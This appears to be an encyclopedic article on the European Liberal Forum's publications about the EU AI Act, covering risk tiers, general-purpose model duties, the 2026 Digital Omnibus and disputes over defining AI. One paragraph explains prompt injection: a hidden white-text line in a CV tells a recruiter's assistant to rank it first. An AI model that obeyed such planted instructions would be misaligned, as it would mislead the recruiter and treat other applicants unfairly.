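# The European Liberal Forum's publications on the EU AI Act

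## The European Liberal Forum and the AI Act

The European Liberal Forum (ELF) is the political foundation of the Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe (ALDE) Party, which unites liberal parties from across the continent. It publishes research and organises events and training. Since 2019 it has published several works on how the European Union (EU) should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). The EU adopted the AI Act, a general law on AI, in 2024 and amended it in 2026. ELF's earliest works on AI regulation appeared before the Act was proposed, and the latest appeared when companies already had to comply with parts of it.

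### The foundation and its publications

The European Liberal Forum (ELF) was founded in 2007. In an older description of itself, ELF counted 47 member organisations and said it was close to the ALDE Party but independent from it. The number of members had risen to 57 by the time of *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a volume that Aristovnik, Ravšelj and Tomaževič (2024) edited for the foundation. The members are national foundations and think tanks, among them NEOS Lab in Austria and Zavod 14, a non-profit organisation in Celje, Slovenia, that promotes social liberal ideas. The APPF, the EU authority that registers European parties and their foundations, registered ELF in July 2017, according to the authority's *European Liberal Forum* entry. ELF often publishes books with support from a member organisation and partial funding from the European Parliament.

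Seven publications bear on the AI Act or on the plans for it:

- Košmerlj, Bratko and colleagues (2019), *How to Regulate AI?*: a policy paper by six authors, with Gregor Plantarič as editor.
- European Liberal Forum, *AI.EU* (2020): policy recommendations, with the Institute for Politics and Society, a Czech think tank.
- Erich Prem, *A Creative European Approach to Digital Intelligence* (2021): a short paper.
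- Tomaževič, Ravšelj and Aristovnik (2023), *Artificial Intelligence for Human-Centric Society*: an edited volume, with Zavod 14 and the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation.
- Cappelletti and Muradyan (2023): a web article of 5 December 2023 by two members of ELF's staff.
- *The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the volume by Aristovnik and colleagues: eleven chapters, with the same two partners as the 2023 volume.
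- Cappelletti, Schulz and Borgne (2025), *Designing Europe's Future*: a study in ELF's series on technology and politics.

A search found no ELF policy brief devoted to the Act or to the trilogue, the negotiation over an EU law's final text between the European Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the European Commission.

The recommendations of 2020, Prem's paper and the books of 2024 and 2025 all carry much the same notice that the views are the authors' alone and do not necessarily reflect those of the European Parliament or ELF. The 2024 volume adds that neither institution is responsible for the content. ELF's choice to publish these texts is some evidence of the ideas it wanted to circulate, but it did not adopt their proposals as its own. A claim in one of them is therefore the position of whoever signed the chapter, not of ELF.

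This is more than a legal formality, because contributors to the 2019 paper contradict each other. Aljaž Košmerlj finds it unfathomable that merely continuing current methods would produce self-improving AI, and complains that wild speculation distracts from real problems such as targeted political advertising. But Janek Musek writes that AI could surpass human intelligence within about two generations and might decide that humanity is unnecessary. Contributors also disagree about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Kasia Söderlund finds that its stricter rules did not stall machine learning in the EU, while Aleks Jakulin calls it exceedingly costly and hard to enforce against foreign firms. Jakulin also argues that Russia and China in many ways control the dangers of AI better than the West does, a view few would attribute to a liberal party.

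Two proposals in that paper nevertheless resemble the method the EU later chose. Košmerlj wanted AI systems to be certified, with proof that each works well enough for the sensitivity of its task, and compared this to the oversight of medicines. Jakulin suggested sorting systems by the maximum damage they could cause. He thought penalties after the fact would come too late, and wanted regulators to start with the most threatening failures instead of an all-encompassing law.

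### Renew Europe and the making of the Act

ELF has no vote on EU laws. Liberal members of the European Parliament do, and they sit in the Renew Europe group. According to the encyclopedia article *Alliance of Liberals and Democrats for Europe Party*, the group succeeded the ALDE group in June 2019 and consists mainly of parties that belong to the ALDE Party or the European Democratic Party. Statements by the group are political commitments, unlike chapters in ELF books. Some people are involved with both organisations. Svenja Hahn, one of the group's negotiators on the Act, was president of the ALDE Party by 2025 and wrote the foreword to that year's ELF study.

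The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Parliament's committees on civil liberties (LIBE) and on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO) then led the work. Dragoș Tudorache of Renew Europe was rapporteur in LIBE, the member in charge of drafting Parliament's position. Hahn was shadow rapporteur in IMCO, negotiating for her group. When the committees adopted their text in May 2023, she said it bore "a clear liberal handwriting" and defied "conservative surveillance wishes and left-wing fantasies of over-regulation", according to Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023). She singled out the ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces and the stronger provisions on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it.

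Hahn was speaking of a negotiating position, before the trilogue. The final Act kept a narrower form of the ban she praised. It prohibits the police from identifying people remotely in public places in real time, but treats identification after the event, for example of a shoplifter in recorded footage, as a high-risk use that is lawful under conditions. Tudorache stressed that Parliament had added provisions on foundation models and generative AI to the Commission's text. "Foundation model" was then the usual name for what the Act calls a general-purpose AI model.

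Kalpakos (2023) recounts in *Defining the Future* that the last trilogue session began on 6 December 2023 and ended in a provisional agreement, and that Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024. The member states had approved it unanimously on 2 February 2024, as Cappelletti and Muradyan noted in an update to their article. The regulation is dated 13 June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August 2024.

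The meaning of "AI system" was in dispute until late in the process, as Đorđe Krivokapić, Andrea Nikolić and Ivona Živković describe in the first chapter of the volume by Aristovnik and colleagues. The negotiators drew on a definition that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development revised in November 2023. Under it, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. Systems differ in how autonomously they work and how far they adapt after deployment. The revision dropped the earlier condition that humans define the system's objectives and added "content" to the list of outputs, which brought text and image generators clearly within the definition.

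### Risk tiers

The Act regulates most AI by its use, so the same technique can be subject to heavy duties in one setting and none in another. It sorts uses into four tiers, which the European Commission sets out with examples.

The top category covers practices that the Act bans outright, such as social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal traits. The original Act had eight prohibitions, and the 2026 amendment added a ninth.

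The next tier down is high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers sensitive uses in areas including education, employment, credit scoring, policing and border control. It can also count as high-risk if it is a safety component in a product, such as a lift, that falls under the EU product laws listed in Annex I and already needs an independent safety assessment. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, must assess and reduce risks, use good-quality data, keep logs, write detailed documentation, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the system is accurate, robust and secure. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties, chiefly oversight and monitoring.

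A provider can conclude that its system falls in one of the sensitive fields listed in Annex III but is not high-risk, because it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. This exception matters when estimating what the Act costs companies, because only some of the systems in the listed fields must meet the full requirements.

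The third tier carries transparency duties. A chatbot is the usual example, since people should know they are talking to a machine. Providers of generative AI must also make its output identifiable as artificial. The fourth tier covers everything else, such as spam filters, and the Act introduces no rules for it. According to the Commission, the vast majority of AI systems in use in the EU fall in this tier.

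### General-purpose AI models

A law that regulates AI by its use has difficulty classifying a model with many uses, such as the one behind a chatbot. The Act therefore includes separate duties for general-purpose AI models. Under the legal definition, which the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains, such a model displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems. The Act's preamble uses size as an indication of generality. It treats models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) as general enough if they were trained at scale on large amounts of data.

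Every provider of such a model must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. It must also keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the model. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use.

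Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or from others with comparable impact. The Act sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations, the number of arithmetic steps in training. The Commission estimated in early 2025 that training at this level cost tens of millions of euros. The Commission can raise the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The open-source exemption does not cover these models.

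These duties apply to the model however it is used. A company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model still has to meet the high-risk requirements for the tool, and the model's provider has to supply information to help it do so. A small firm therefore depends heavily on what its supplier discloses.

### Who enforces the Act

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models. It can demand documentation, evaluate a model, require corrections and impose fines. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market meet legal requirements, supervise most AI systems. A board of member-state representatives, a scientific panel and a forum of stakeholders advise on how to apply the Act.

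The 2026 amendment moved part of this work to Brussels. The AI Office now has sole responsibility for many systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It is also responsible for AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for several sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure, the courts and AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, and for outside companies that only use a system the AI Office supervises.

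### The Digital Omnibus and the timetable

The amending law is the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026. Renew Europe again had a leading role, since its member Michael McNamara was one of Parliament's two rapporteurs (Pisonero Hernández, *AI omnibus, European Commission confident of agreement*).

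Its main effect was to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems. The date for the uses in Annex III moved sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products moved twelve months, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Commission also gives the new dates in its official overview of the Act. The full timetable is now as follows.

| Date of application | Rules |
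|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; duties on staff knowledge of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; governance rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk uses in Annex III |
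| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The lawmakers gave their reasons in the preamble. Technical standards and national authorities were late, which made the compliance burden on companies "heavier than expected". The lawmakers thus concede something to critics who had warned about costs, but they blame missing preparation, and the core requirements for high-risk systems remain in place.

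Other changes reduce the burden on companies more directly. The Omnibus extends simplified documentation, already available to small and medium-sized companies, to somewhat larger firms called "small mid-caps". Employers must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level. Most regulation of AI in machinery moves from the Act to the EU's machinery law, which is to receive equivalent safety requirements. Each member state must have at least one regulatory sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with others. The AI Office may also open one at EU level for the systems it supervises, with priority for smaller companies.

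The postponement also lets older systems stay in use longer without meeting the new requirements. A high-risk system already on the market by its compliance date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

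## Early papers against heavy regulation, 2020 and 2021

Two of the foundation's publications discussed AI regulation before the EU had an AI law. *AI.EU* appeared in January 2020, after the incoming Commission promised a legal framework for AI within its first 100 days. Erich Prem's paper followed in 2021, some months after the Commission published its proposal. Both warn that strict rules could hold back European AI, but accept that some rules are necessary.

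### Strict lines and a light touch

The European Liberal Forum's *AI.EU* is unsigned and mostly concerns money and research, such as regional research hubs and grants to attract foreign scientists. On the law, it calls for the EU to draw strict lines against misuse, as it did for personal data with the GDPR, and to give companies legal certainty. It also calls for light regulation and says lawmakers should legislate "only to answer market demand".

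The first three are compatible, since a law could ban a few uses, define them precisely and leave everything else alone. The paper seems to favour something like this, because it calls for the coming law to concentrate on "red lines" and mentions facial recognition as a technology that needs clear limits. But the GDPR is an awkward model for such a law, since it covers nearly all handling of personal data by organisations, harmful or not.

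If market demand means that companies ask for clear rules, the condition supports legal certainty. It is harder to reconcile with the authors' fear of misuse by states. They wrote that China was using AI to oppress minorities and political opponents, and they wanted no such systems imported into Europe for public or private use. A passer-by whom the police identify by camera is not a customer of the company that made the software, so the company has no commercial reason to ask for a ban. Taken literally, the condition would rule out some of the bans the authors wanted.

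They were also undecided about how binding the rules should be. They wrote that ethics without law was not enough, yet two sentences later they singled out soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that courts cannot enforce. One of their requests was that people should know whether information came from a human or a machine, and the Act's transparency rules now require this in many cases.

The most specific warning is in a footnote, which says that writing a legally binding definition of AI for regulatory purposes could seriously undermine the freedom of research. The EU had no such definition at the time. The warning conflicts with the paper's support for legal certainty, because a company cannot know whether a law on AI applies to it unless the law defines AI. The Act does define AI, and it protects research through separate exemptions.

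### Prem's case for experiments

Prem, a computer scientist and philosopher who runs a technology consultancy, wrote *A Creative European Approach to Digital Intelligence* for the European Liberal Forum and NEOS Lab. He cited the Commission's proposal and objected to the attitude behind it, but did not go through its articles.

Prem expected AI to become one of several ordinary ways of programming, useful where step-by-step algorithms work poorly, as in recognising patterns. It would often be a small part of a larger program. In a speech recogniser, for example, a trained neural network is likely to be one component, while conventional code handles most of the input, output and communication. A law on AI would therefore apply to a large part of all software, well beyond the few products people think of as intelligent.

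A conventional programmer analyses a problem, specifies what the program must do and designs a sequence of steps. In machine learning, the developer applies a general method that fits a statistical model to data. This can succeed without a deep understanding of the problem, but the developer learns exactly how the model behaves only after building and testing it. The same data can produce different models if its order or the starting values change, and one may do the task well while another fails. Prem concluded that developers need the freedom to experiment and fail.

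Prem therefore objects that complex rules discourage developers from trying out ideas, because they must understand the rules first. He gave no evidence that this happens, such as a survey of developers or an example of an abandoned project, though it is plausible for a small team without a lawyer. But the experimental nature of AI is also a good reason to require tests before a model is used to decide who gets a loan, since nobody knows how it behaves until someone tests it. Prem's argument is much stronger for freedom before release than after it, and his recommendations mostly follow that distinction.

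Prem called the prevailing attitude in Europe a "deficit" view. European strategies dwelt on the dangers of AI, such as biased decisions and lost jobs, and on Europe's weaknesses, such as lower investment and less access to personal data. He found it paradoxical that policymakers warned of Europe falling behind, yet expected it to remove the dangers of AI before any product reached the market. He preferred to start from what Europe does well.

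Prem's main counterexample to the deficit view was embedded systems, the computers built into other devices, from cars to home heating. Europe was strong in this field. Its car makers and their suppliers had long experience with such systems, and engineering companies often employed people who knew mathematics and statistics. Privacy, a central worry in European debates, was less of an issue because much of the data described machines and could not be traced to a person. Prem thought such fields ideal for "considerable experimentation".

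However, faulty braking software can kill someone without processing any personal data, so EU law also regulates AI that serves as a safety component. The Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act, has since moved somewhat in Prem's direction. Under its preamble, software intended solely to improve performance, efficiency or convenience has no safety function. The Act has always left vehicle-safety laws to adopt corresponding requirements for cars, and it now treats machinery in much the same way. The rules thus depend on the danger to people, whereas a test based on personal data would put a braking system and a heating optimiser in the same class.

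Prem also recommended health care, education and culture as fields for AI. He acknowledged that privacy was a central concern in medicine. He pointed out that AI had already been used to grade tests neutrally, but education is one of the sensitive fields in Annex III, so grading software can be high-risk.

He added that nobody can regulate every possible risk, and that education should turn "passive citizens" into engaged consumers and skilled workers. Such education helps people who choose a product themselves, but does little for job applicants who never see the software that sorts their CVs.

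### Research, sandboxes and small firms in the Act

Four of Prem's recommendations directly concern the law: freedom in the research phase, attention to the cost of compliance, equal treatment throughout the EU, and simple sandboxes. The Act contains something on each, but this does not show that lawmakers followed his paper, because the Commission's earlier proposal already included sandboxes and measures for small providers.

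Prem asked for a clear separation between rules for research and rules for products on the market. Bias, for instance, might be acceptable in an early prototype if researchers had properly identified it. Article 2 of the Act contains two research exemptions, shown in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended Act. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. The second exemption matters more to companies because it applies even if they intend to sell the result.

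Neither exemption removes other EU law, so researchers who use personal data must still obey the GDPR. This partly supports Prem's preference for machine data. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. To run such a test on a high-risk system outside a sandbox, a provider must follow Article 60 and submit a plan to the market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. The test may last six months and can be extended by six more. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

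The Act therefore exempts laboratory experiments and regulates those that affect the public, which is close to what Prem wanted. It still discourages research somewhat, because a developer who plans to sell a high-risk system will later have to document the system's data and design, and so has reason to study the requirements early.

Prem asked for "simple and light-weight" sandboxes that many kinds of participants could easily join. Under Article 57, a company enters a sandbox with a plan agreed with the authority and receives an exit report when it leaves. Other authorities must take that report into account in the company's favour when they assess the product. If the company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaching the Act, though it remains liable for damage to others.

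Article 58 leaves the detailed procedures to the Commission but requires them to be simple. Small and medium-sized companies must normally be able to take part free of charge, and applicants must have an answer within three months. Participation in one country must have the same legal effect in all the others. A company that wants to reuse personal data collected for another purpose must meet all ten conditions in Article 59, the first of which limits such reuse to systems that serve a substantial public interest. The Digital Omnibus reduced companies' paperwork somewhat by merging the plan for real-world tests into the sandbox plan, but it also gave member states an extra year to open their sandboxes.

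Equal treatment has partly improved, because the Act applies directly in every member state. But the new Article 60a lets each state decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI in vehicles, machinery and certain other products, so a manufacturer may be able to test in one country but not another.

The law helps small firms mostly by making procedures easier. Article 62 gives them priority access to sandboxes, training, and lower fees for system assessments. Article 63 originally let the smallest companies use a simplified quality management system, and the Omnibus extended this to all small and medium-sized companies. Article 63 keeps all the other requirements for high-risk systems.

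Where regulation was essential, Prem had asked only for light procedures, so the Act partly meets his request. Critics of the requirements themselves want larger changes. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". If Raposo is right, simpler paperwork does not remove the main cost. Prem urged lawmakers to consider the cost to developers but did not estimate it, so his paper does not show how much relief would be enough.

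### How much software counts as AI

How much software the Act covers depends on its definition of an AI system. In their chapter of the volume by Aristovnik and colleagues, Krivokapić, Nikolić and Živković argue that legal certainty requires a clear definition, whereas *AI.EU* expresses the fear that one would harm research. Their account of the negotiations starts with a 2018 Commission text, also reprinted in *AI.EU*, that described AI as systems displaying "intelligent behaviour". They consider this wording too descriptive for a law.

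The 2021 proposal relied on a list of techniques instead. Software was AI if it had been developed with a listed technique and could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives set by humans. The list covered machine learning and logic-based methods, but also statistical approaches and search and optimisation methods. Prem's claim holds up well against this draft, because route planners, timetabling programs and ordinary statistical software all use such methods.

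The final definition has no list and closely follows the OECD's wording on inference, autonomy and adaptiveness. Krivokapić and colleagues explain inference as the ability to derive outputs from input, and also models or algorithms from data. Autonomy is some independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness is the ability to learn and change while in use. They also write that the first draft did not mention "content" as an output, but the draft text they reprint includes it.

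Krivokapić and colleagues call autonomy and adaptiveness the main distinguishing elements of AI. But adaptiveness is optional and the Act sets no minimum level of autonomy, so inference must be the main criterion separating AI from other software. The Act's preamble adds that the definition should not cover systems based on rules that people alone have defined. Krivokapić and colleagues therefore exclude a spreadsheet with predefined formulas, an online form that rejects applicants below a certain age, and the statistics package SPSS.

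Credit scoring shows how difficult the boundary can be. Imagine a lender whose analysts take records of past loans and apply logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how strongly income, debt and missed payments predict default. The result is a formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃))

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the applicant's income, debt and number of missed payments. The weights a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ are estimated from the records, and p is the probability of default. The lender installs the formula, never changes the weights, and lets the program reject anyone whose probability is above 10 per cent.

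| Part of the definition | The lender's program |
|---|---|
| Machine-based | Yes |
| Autonomy | Yes: it rejects applicants without human involvement |
| Adaptiveness | None, but the definition does not require it |
| Objective | Explicit: to predict default |
| Output that influences its environment | Yes: a prediction and a decision on the loan |
| Inference | Open to dispute |

In daily use the program only puts numbers into a fixed formula, as a spreadsheet does, but the formula's weights came from data rather than from a person. The European Commission published guidance on such questions in February 2025 and formally issued it that July as *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), the Commission accepts that inference can take place while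 developers build a system. Supervised learning, in which a method learns from examples with known outcomes, is one of the techniques that typically make this possible. Fitting a formula to past loans matches that description, so the lender's program appears to be an AI system. The exclusion of SPSS is then less obvious than Krivokapić and colleagues suggest, since analysts can use SPSS to fit this kind of formula.

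However, the guidelines exclude systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and cite linear and logistic regression as examples. Another law firm, Reed Smith, points out in *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* that the Commission excludes these systems even though it accepts that they can infer. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression does fall within the legal definition.

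The exclusion probably does not help the lender. Orrick illustrates it with a telecommunications program that allocates bandwidth, which is very different from predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A lender could still argue that the exclusion applies. The guidelines would not settle the question, because they are not binding and the Commission expects to update them, according to the European Commission's *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition*.

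Suppose that an experienced loan officer had chosen the same weights by hand. Every applicant would get the same decision as before, but the program would probably fall outside the Act because people alone would have defined the rules. This is not certain, because the guidelines treat some systems that reason from encoded facts and predefined rules as AI, as Reed Smith notes. According to *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, the preamble already contained this contradiction, and the guidelines appear to magnify it.

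Credit scoring is a listed high-risk use, so the lender's program may have to meet the full requirements or none of them, depending on whether it counts as AI. The GDPR applies in either case, since its rules on automated decisions cover programs with or without AI.

For most other software, such as spam filters, it matters much less whether the program counts as AI, because the Act adds no duties either way. Prem was right that AI is hard to separate from ordinary software, even under the narrower final definition. But he wrote as if a law with wide reach would heavily burden all the software it covered. The burden falls mostly on programs used for the purposes the Act lists. For those programs, an unclear definition adds to the cost, because a small lender may need legal advice to find out whether the Act applies.

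## Foundation models and generative AI in the papers of 2023 and 2024

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 dealt with AI built for a particular purpose and placed no specific duties on foundation models. A company that supplied others with a ready-trained model only had to cooperate with them. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. ELF's papers of 2023 and 2024 discussed such models while lawmakers were deciding how to regulate them and shortly after they had decided.

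### How foundation models entered the Act

The member states discussed general-purpose AI before ChatGPT existed, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 deal. Slovenia, then chairing the Council, proposed excluding general-purpose AI from the law. France, the next chair, wanted to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems used for high-risk purposes. The Council kept this approach in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022, but postponed the details. A provider could avoid the requirements by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

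Parliament's text of 14 June 2023 went further. It required providers of foundation models to work with independent experts to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, including those to people's health and rights, the environment and democracy. It also required providers of generative models to design them not to produce illegal content. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, recount that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the member states that challenged Parliament's position that autumn. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects until negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour session.

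### Where the risk comes from

The day before that last session began, ELF published *In a world where all technologies advance quickly together with AI*, an article by two of its staff, Cappelletti and Muradyan (2023). They wrote that the risks of AI "don't come from the technology or the foundational model". They argued that risks often depend on context, so regulators should assess them case by case. They also feared that Europe's instinct to regulate rather than innovate could make it less productive.

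The claim that risks are "often" contextual is partly right. A language model can do little harm when it suggests rhymes to a songwriter, but a great deal when a hospital relies on it for a diagnosis. Farhana Liza draws the same contrast between health care and music in her chapter of the volume by Aristovnik and colleagues. A regulator who looked only at the model could not tell the two cases apart. But if risks are only "often" contextual, some must have another source.

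A group of researchers including Amba Kak, Sarah Myers West and Timnit Gebru had made the opposite case in a policy brief for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry. More than 50 people and institutions signed it. The researchers argued that general-purpose models carry inherent risks, which companies further down the supply chain cannot effectively mitigate. They held that the developer should answer for the training data and the design because it chooses them. Otherwise, they argued, a large developer could profit from other companies' products and use a standard disclaimer to leave those companies with the responsibility. They wanted regulation throughout a product's life, including the model's original development.

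Gstrein and colleagues describe prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document change a model's behaviour, as an effective way around its safeguards. A job applicant could, for example, add a line in white text to a CV telling a recruiter's assistant to rank it first. The recruiter can filter out some of these lines but usually cannot retrain the model. A bank and a hospital with assistants built on the same model would share the weakness because it comes from the model, though the damage would depend on the context.

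Deliberate misuse is even harder to reconcile with the claim. Criminals can use general-purpose AI to write phishing messages or malicious code, and they will not register their use or carry out a risk assessment. The developer is often in the best position to make the model less useful to them. Kak and her co-authors overstate their case if they mean that measures by other companies achieve little, because a recruiter can still have a person read every CV. But such measures do not replace work on the model itself.

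### Duties on the model and the compute threshold

The Act regulates AI models as well as their uses, and its strictest duties for models apply to those that pose systemic risk. The deal defined systemic risk as specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, so under this definition a model is a source of risk before anyone chooses a use for it. The risk must significantly affect the EU market because of the model's reach, and it must involve actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread through products built on the model.

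*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the new duties as an extension of the risk-based approach. This is reasonable, since the heaviest duties still apply where lawmakers expect the greatest harm. However, the Act classifies these models mainly by their capabilities and reach, whereas Cappelletti and Muradyan wanted to judge AI by its context.

Capability is difficult to measure, so the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training exceeded the threshold of 10^25 operations. A developer can estimate the total as follows:

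training compute = operations per second × seconds of training

If a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the chips together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They reach the threshold of 10^25 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. In another chapter of the 2024 volume, Michele Farisco gives the threshold as 10^25 operations "per second", which confuses the total number of operations with the speed. To reach that speed, the company would need 2.5 million times as much computing power.

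The negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, a 100,000-fold range, so the choice was partly a judgement about how many companies to include. The measure also becomes less reliable over time, because smaller models trained on more and better data can outperform larger ones. This is one reason the Commission can change the threshold or use other criteria, such as results on standard tests. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold can also try to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

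### The update and the proposal for a treaty

Cappelletti and Muradyan updated their article on 6 February 2024, four days after the member states voted for the agreed text. (The Council formally approved it on 21 May.) They praised a "flexible and strong set of rules" that supported innovation while protecting consumers and society, and saw a philosophical shift towards smart policymaking. They did not mention the law's duties on models. Their statement that risk does not come from the foundation model remained in the article below the update, so readers would not learn that the law they praised was based on a different view.

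The article also called for a global AI treaty. In December the authors thought a treaty was far off and wanted the EU to talk to the countries leading in AI. In the update they said the EU's next task was to present the Act internationally and campaign for a treaty. They did not suggest what a treaty should prohibit, who would enforce it or why countries with lighter rules would sign.

On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is the general kind of treaty the authors wanted, though not a global one. Gstrein and colleagues considered the AI Act more prominent because of its breadth, more detailed provisions and binding force.

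### Regulating a technology that keeps changing

Hin-Yan Liu, writing in the 2023 volume by Tomaževič and colleagues, doubts that regulating either AI technology or its uses can work by conventional means. Liu argues that a law on the technology needs a definition of AI, and that definitions either rest on the vague idea of intelligence or list techniques that go out of date. A law on uses depends on existing legal categories, which AI may not fit. For example, a self-driving car acts with some independence, but the law divides the world into persons and objects, and only persons can be responsible.

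Liu gives three further reasons why AI is difficult to regulate. One is that gradual technical improvements can have new kinds of effects, while lawmakers usually wait for harm before they respond and expect the future to resemble the present. For example, faster mobile connections first brought web pages to phones and then video, and a rule about connection speeds would not have addressed how this changed society.

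Another reason is that some effects are hard to notice. The law protects people when a machine makes a decision about them, for example through the GDPR's limits on automated decisions, but it offers much less protection when AI influences the decisions people make themselves. Because the law treats those decisions as their own, it may protect the result of the influence.

The last reason is a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can easily change a technology while it is new but cannot yet foresee the need, and by the time the need is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a British royal commission of 1908, which thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

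Liu only partly accepts the dilemma, because lawmakers have more than one chance to act. Liu prefers regulation that works like a thermostat, with constant monitoring and small corrections. Each use of AI also raises its own dilemma, so a single strategy for all AI might be unwise. In 2026, most machinery rules were moved from the Act to a more specialised law, which is a small step in the direction Liu suggests.

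The Commission's proposal was out of date on foundation models within two years, which supports Liu's doubts about foresight. But the episode also shows that lawmakers can correct a mistake before a law takes effect. The Commission can adjust the compute threshold to change which models the stricter duties cover, but the EU has to amend the law to change the duties themselves.

Liu's most ambitious proposal is that regulation should start from a vision of a good world with AI instead of responding to the latest controversy. Liu acknowledges that people disagree about what that vision should be. This is a serious difficulty in a democracy, because people who want very different futures can agree to ban a particular harm without agreeing on a shared vision.

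### Personal data in training

Farisco's chapter describes how the Italian data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT under the GDPR on 30 March 2023, before the AI Act existed. The authority objected that OpenAI had not properly informed people about its use of their data and lacked a sufficient legal basis for training on it. It also objected that ChatGPT could give false information about real people and that nothing stopped children under 13 from using it.

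OpenAI suspended ChatGPT in Italy and restored it within about a month. In that time, it published an explanation of how it used personal data in training and gave people in Europe a form to object, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also let them request the deletion of incorrect information and asked new users for their date of birth. The age check was weak, since a child could enter a false date. In January 2024, Italy's data protection authority formally accused OpenAI of breaking the GDPR.

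Farisco wrote while the Italian Data Protection Authority's final decision on OpenAI was pending. The authority published the decision on 20 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026). The authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Court of Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount, and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026.

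According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), the court ruled that the Italian authority no longer had jurisdiction, and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads on cross-border cases. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. In February 2024 the Irish authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European establishment. The court held that the Italian authority should have handed over the unfinished case to the Irish authority, which now has jurisdiction over the alleged breaches.

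The annulled decision was the only final one in Europe on the period of ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The annulment could still be appealed at the time of publication. The article also credits the Italian ban with concrete improvements to ChatGPT within weeks, so the authority's quick temporary order achieved more than its fine, which took over a year and a half.

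The case is also relevant to the argument about context, because one of the main accusations concerned the collection of training data, which happens before anyone uses the model. The GDPR therefore already regulated part of a model's development, independently of the AI Act.

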